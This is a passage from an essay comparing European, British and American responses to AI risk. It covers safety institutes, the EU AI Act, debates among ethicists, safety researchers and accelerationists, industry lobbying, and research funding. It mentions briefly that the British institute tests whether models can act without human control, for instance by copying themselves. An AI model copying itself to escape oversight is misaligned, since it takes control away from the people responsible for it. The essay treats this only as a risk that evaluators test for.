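British politicians are a partial exception. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 lawmakers back a campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security, though 125 is less than a tenth of the members of both houses of Parliament. A former Defence Secretary argues for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. English-speaking governments are also divided. Australia, Canada and Ireland signed the 2025 Paris summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

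### Testing for weapons, banning emotion detectors

Governments differed more than their citizens did. Britain set up a task force on frontier models in spring 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same week. France followed in January 2025 and Germany in August 2026. France and the European Union were among the ten members that launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, but Germany and Italy did not join in their own right.

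The British institute tests whether models can help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether they can act without human control, for instance by copying themselves. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

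The first parts of the EU's AI Act to take effect, in February 2025, were bans on particular uses of AI. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and police may not use it to predict, from a personality profile alone, that someone will commit a crime. The duties for the most powerful models took effect six months later.

This is a real difference in priorities, though the British institute and the AI Act also do different jobs. The institute tests models to find out what they will do, which a law alone cannot show, but it has no power to forbid anything. American law is also more mixed than the work of the federal institute suggests. New York City has enforced a rule requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In September 2025 California adopted a law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and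 report serious incidents. By then the EU's Code of Practice covered nearly the same dangers as the British institute, though Europe had reached them about two years later and by a different route.

### A quarrel with three camps

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) divides the debate without regard to nationality into ethicists, safety researchers and "accelerationists", who fear that too much caution will hold AI back. Any two camps can unite against the third. Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, teamed up with Melanie Mitchell in the 2023 debate against Bengio and Max Tegmark. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists because both hope to have superintelligence eventually. Häggström wants ethicists and safety researchers to join forces against the accelerationists.

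Something like the alliance Häggström wants had already formed in Brussels. In April 2023 Gebru was one of dozens of people who signed a paper by the AI Now Institute in New York, asking the Union to keep general-purpose models in the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute was asking for the same thing, even though the two groups disagreed about extinction. Häggström does not discuss European law, so he misses the best example of the alliance he proposes.

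His psychological explanations also fit Americans better than Europeans. He suggests that ethicists who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to understand a danger that would kill everyone equally. That does not describe Luciano Floridi or Julian Nida-Rümelin, who object to the idea that machines think, or Benanti, who belongs partly to both camps. Arthur Mensch of Mistral is also hard to classify, because he wants Europe to have its own AI more than he wants AI in general to go faster.

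Häggström cites Virginia Dignum, a professor in Sweden, as a typical example of an ethicist whose arguments against existential risk fail. He does not mention that she sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. In Europe, some people in this dispute also advised lawmakers, which raises the question of whether their philosophy changed the law.

### Did philosophers move the law?

Floridi, Nida-Rümelin and Thomas Metzinger all served on official advisory bodies, but advisers often tell officials what they already want to hear. To show that philosophers changed the law, a historian would need an official draft written before they gave advice and a later one that included something they had asked for and officials had not already planned. The historian would also have to rule out the influence of campaigners and companies, who were sending in requests at the same time.

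Officials usually took up these ideas before philosophers such as Floridi did. A French law of January 1978 forbade judges to base a decision about someone's behaviour on an automated profile. The European Union limited fully automated decisions in its data protection rules in 1995 and again in 2016. When the expert group adopted "explicability" in 2018, it named something European lawmakers had wanted for decades.

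The ban on social scoring is a better candidate, because Metzinger had proposed it before the Commission did. But by then, reports about China had persuaded many other people that a ban was a good idea. A ban on uncontrollable AI, another of his red lines, would have been stronger evidence, but the Commission left it out.

By the same test, influence from outside the Union is easier to trace than any influence of Floridi's on the Act. Recital 110 uses the Bletchley wording, and Bengio, a Canadian, helped write the Code of Practice.

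Philosophical tradition is also a poor predictor of European opinion. Anyone who had read only the continental philosophers Günther Anders and Hans Jonas would expect Europeans to be more frightened than people in the English-speaking world. Social Europe explains the gap in public opinion without philosophy, noting that Europe is not leading the race to build frontier models, has seen less local opposition to giant data centres, and has not yet had a wave of job losses attributed to AI. Mandate's poll did not test these explanations, but they fit the pessimism about jobs in YouGov's figures.

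### The law that Brussels already had

Legal habit explains much more about the AI Act. The Union can harmonise rules for products sold in its single market, and its institutions must respect fundamental rights, but its treaties leave national security to the member states. Brussels officials acting on AI would naturally turn to the rules for lifts, toys and medical devices, under which a manufacturer assesses its product, keeps the paperwork and attaches a CE mark. British ministers could start from national security and call on their own intelligence agencies.

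Britain is also the best evidence that regulatory habit does not fully explain the difference. It applied the Union's product rules until the end of 2020 and founded its AI Safety Institute less than three years later. Product law also gave the Union's negotiators little reason to add duties for models that have no particular use. That reason came from ChatGPT and from people who were already arguing that the models themselves could be dangerous.

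### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the lobbyists

Companies had access to senior Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, counted 97 meetings that these officials held about AI in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups 12, and academics one. In 2025 the Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. These sums are based on what companies declare and cover lobbying on every digital law, not just the AI Act.

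The link between industry and government was closest in France. Cédric O, the digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and publicly argued against strict rules for AI models. In Germany, the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding from Bosch, SAP and others in November 2023. That same month, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models.

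The timing suggests that industrial interest explains that episode well, but industrial interest explains little else. Italy took the same position without a company of comparable weight to protect. Meta, an American company, spent more on lobbying in Brussels than any other technology firm, about €10 million a year. The United States and Britain have the leading laboratories, yet they were among the first to set up safety institutes, so having an AI industry does not necessarily make a country dismissive of catastrophic risk. Being behind may matter more, because a company that is trying to catch up has the most to lose from a pause.

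### Where the posts are

Few people can spend a career on a question unless someone pays them to. Oxford had Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until 2024, Cambridge has had a centre for the study of existential risk since 2012, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley opened in 2016. CeSIA, in Paris, was founded only in 2024. People from elsewhere in Europe helped start both British centres, Bostrom at Oxford and Jaan Tallinn at Cambridge.

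American donors also fund sceptics. Gebru started her institute, DAIR, in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other American donors. The United States therefore has more people who warn of extinction and more who are paid to answer them, so it can look worried or sceptical depending on whom one reads. The Continent had fewer posts of either kind, which may be why so many of the Europeans who spoke up were philosophers with chairs in other subjects, who drew on what they already taught.

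The number of research posts cannot be the whole explanation, since donors also fund places where people already agree with them. Häggström came to accept the argument while working as a mathematician in Gothenburg, and Leonard Dung defends it from Germany. If the new French and German institutes hire people to study loss of control, and researchers in Paris and Berlin then begin to take it more seriously, the lack of posts was probably holding them back. If the institutes study only cyberattacks because ministers ask for nothing else, the more important cause is what those governments want from AI.
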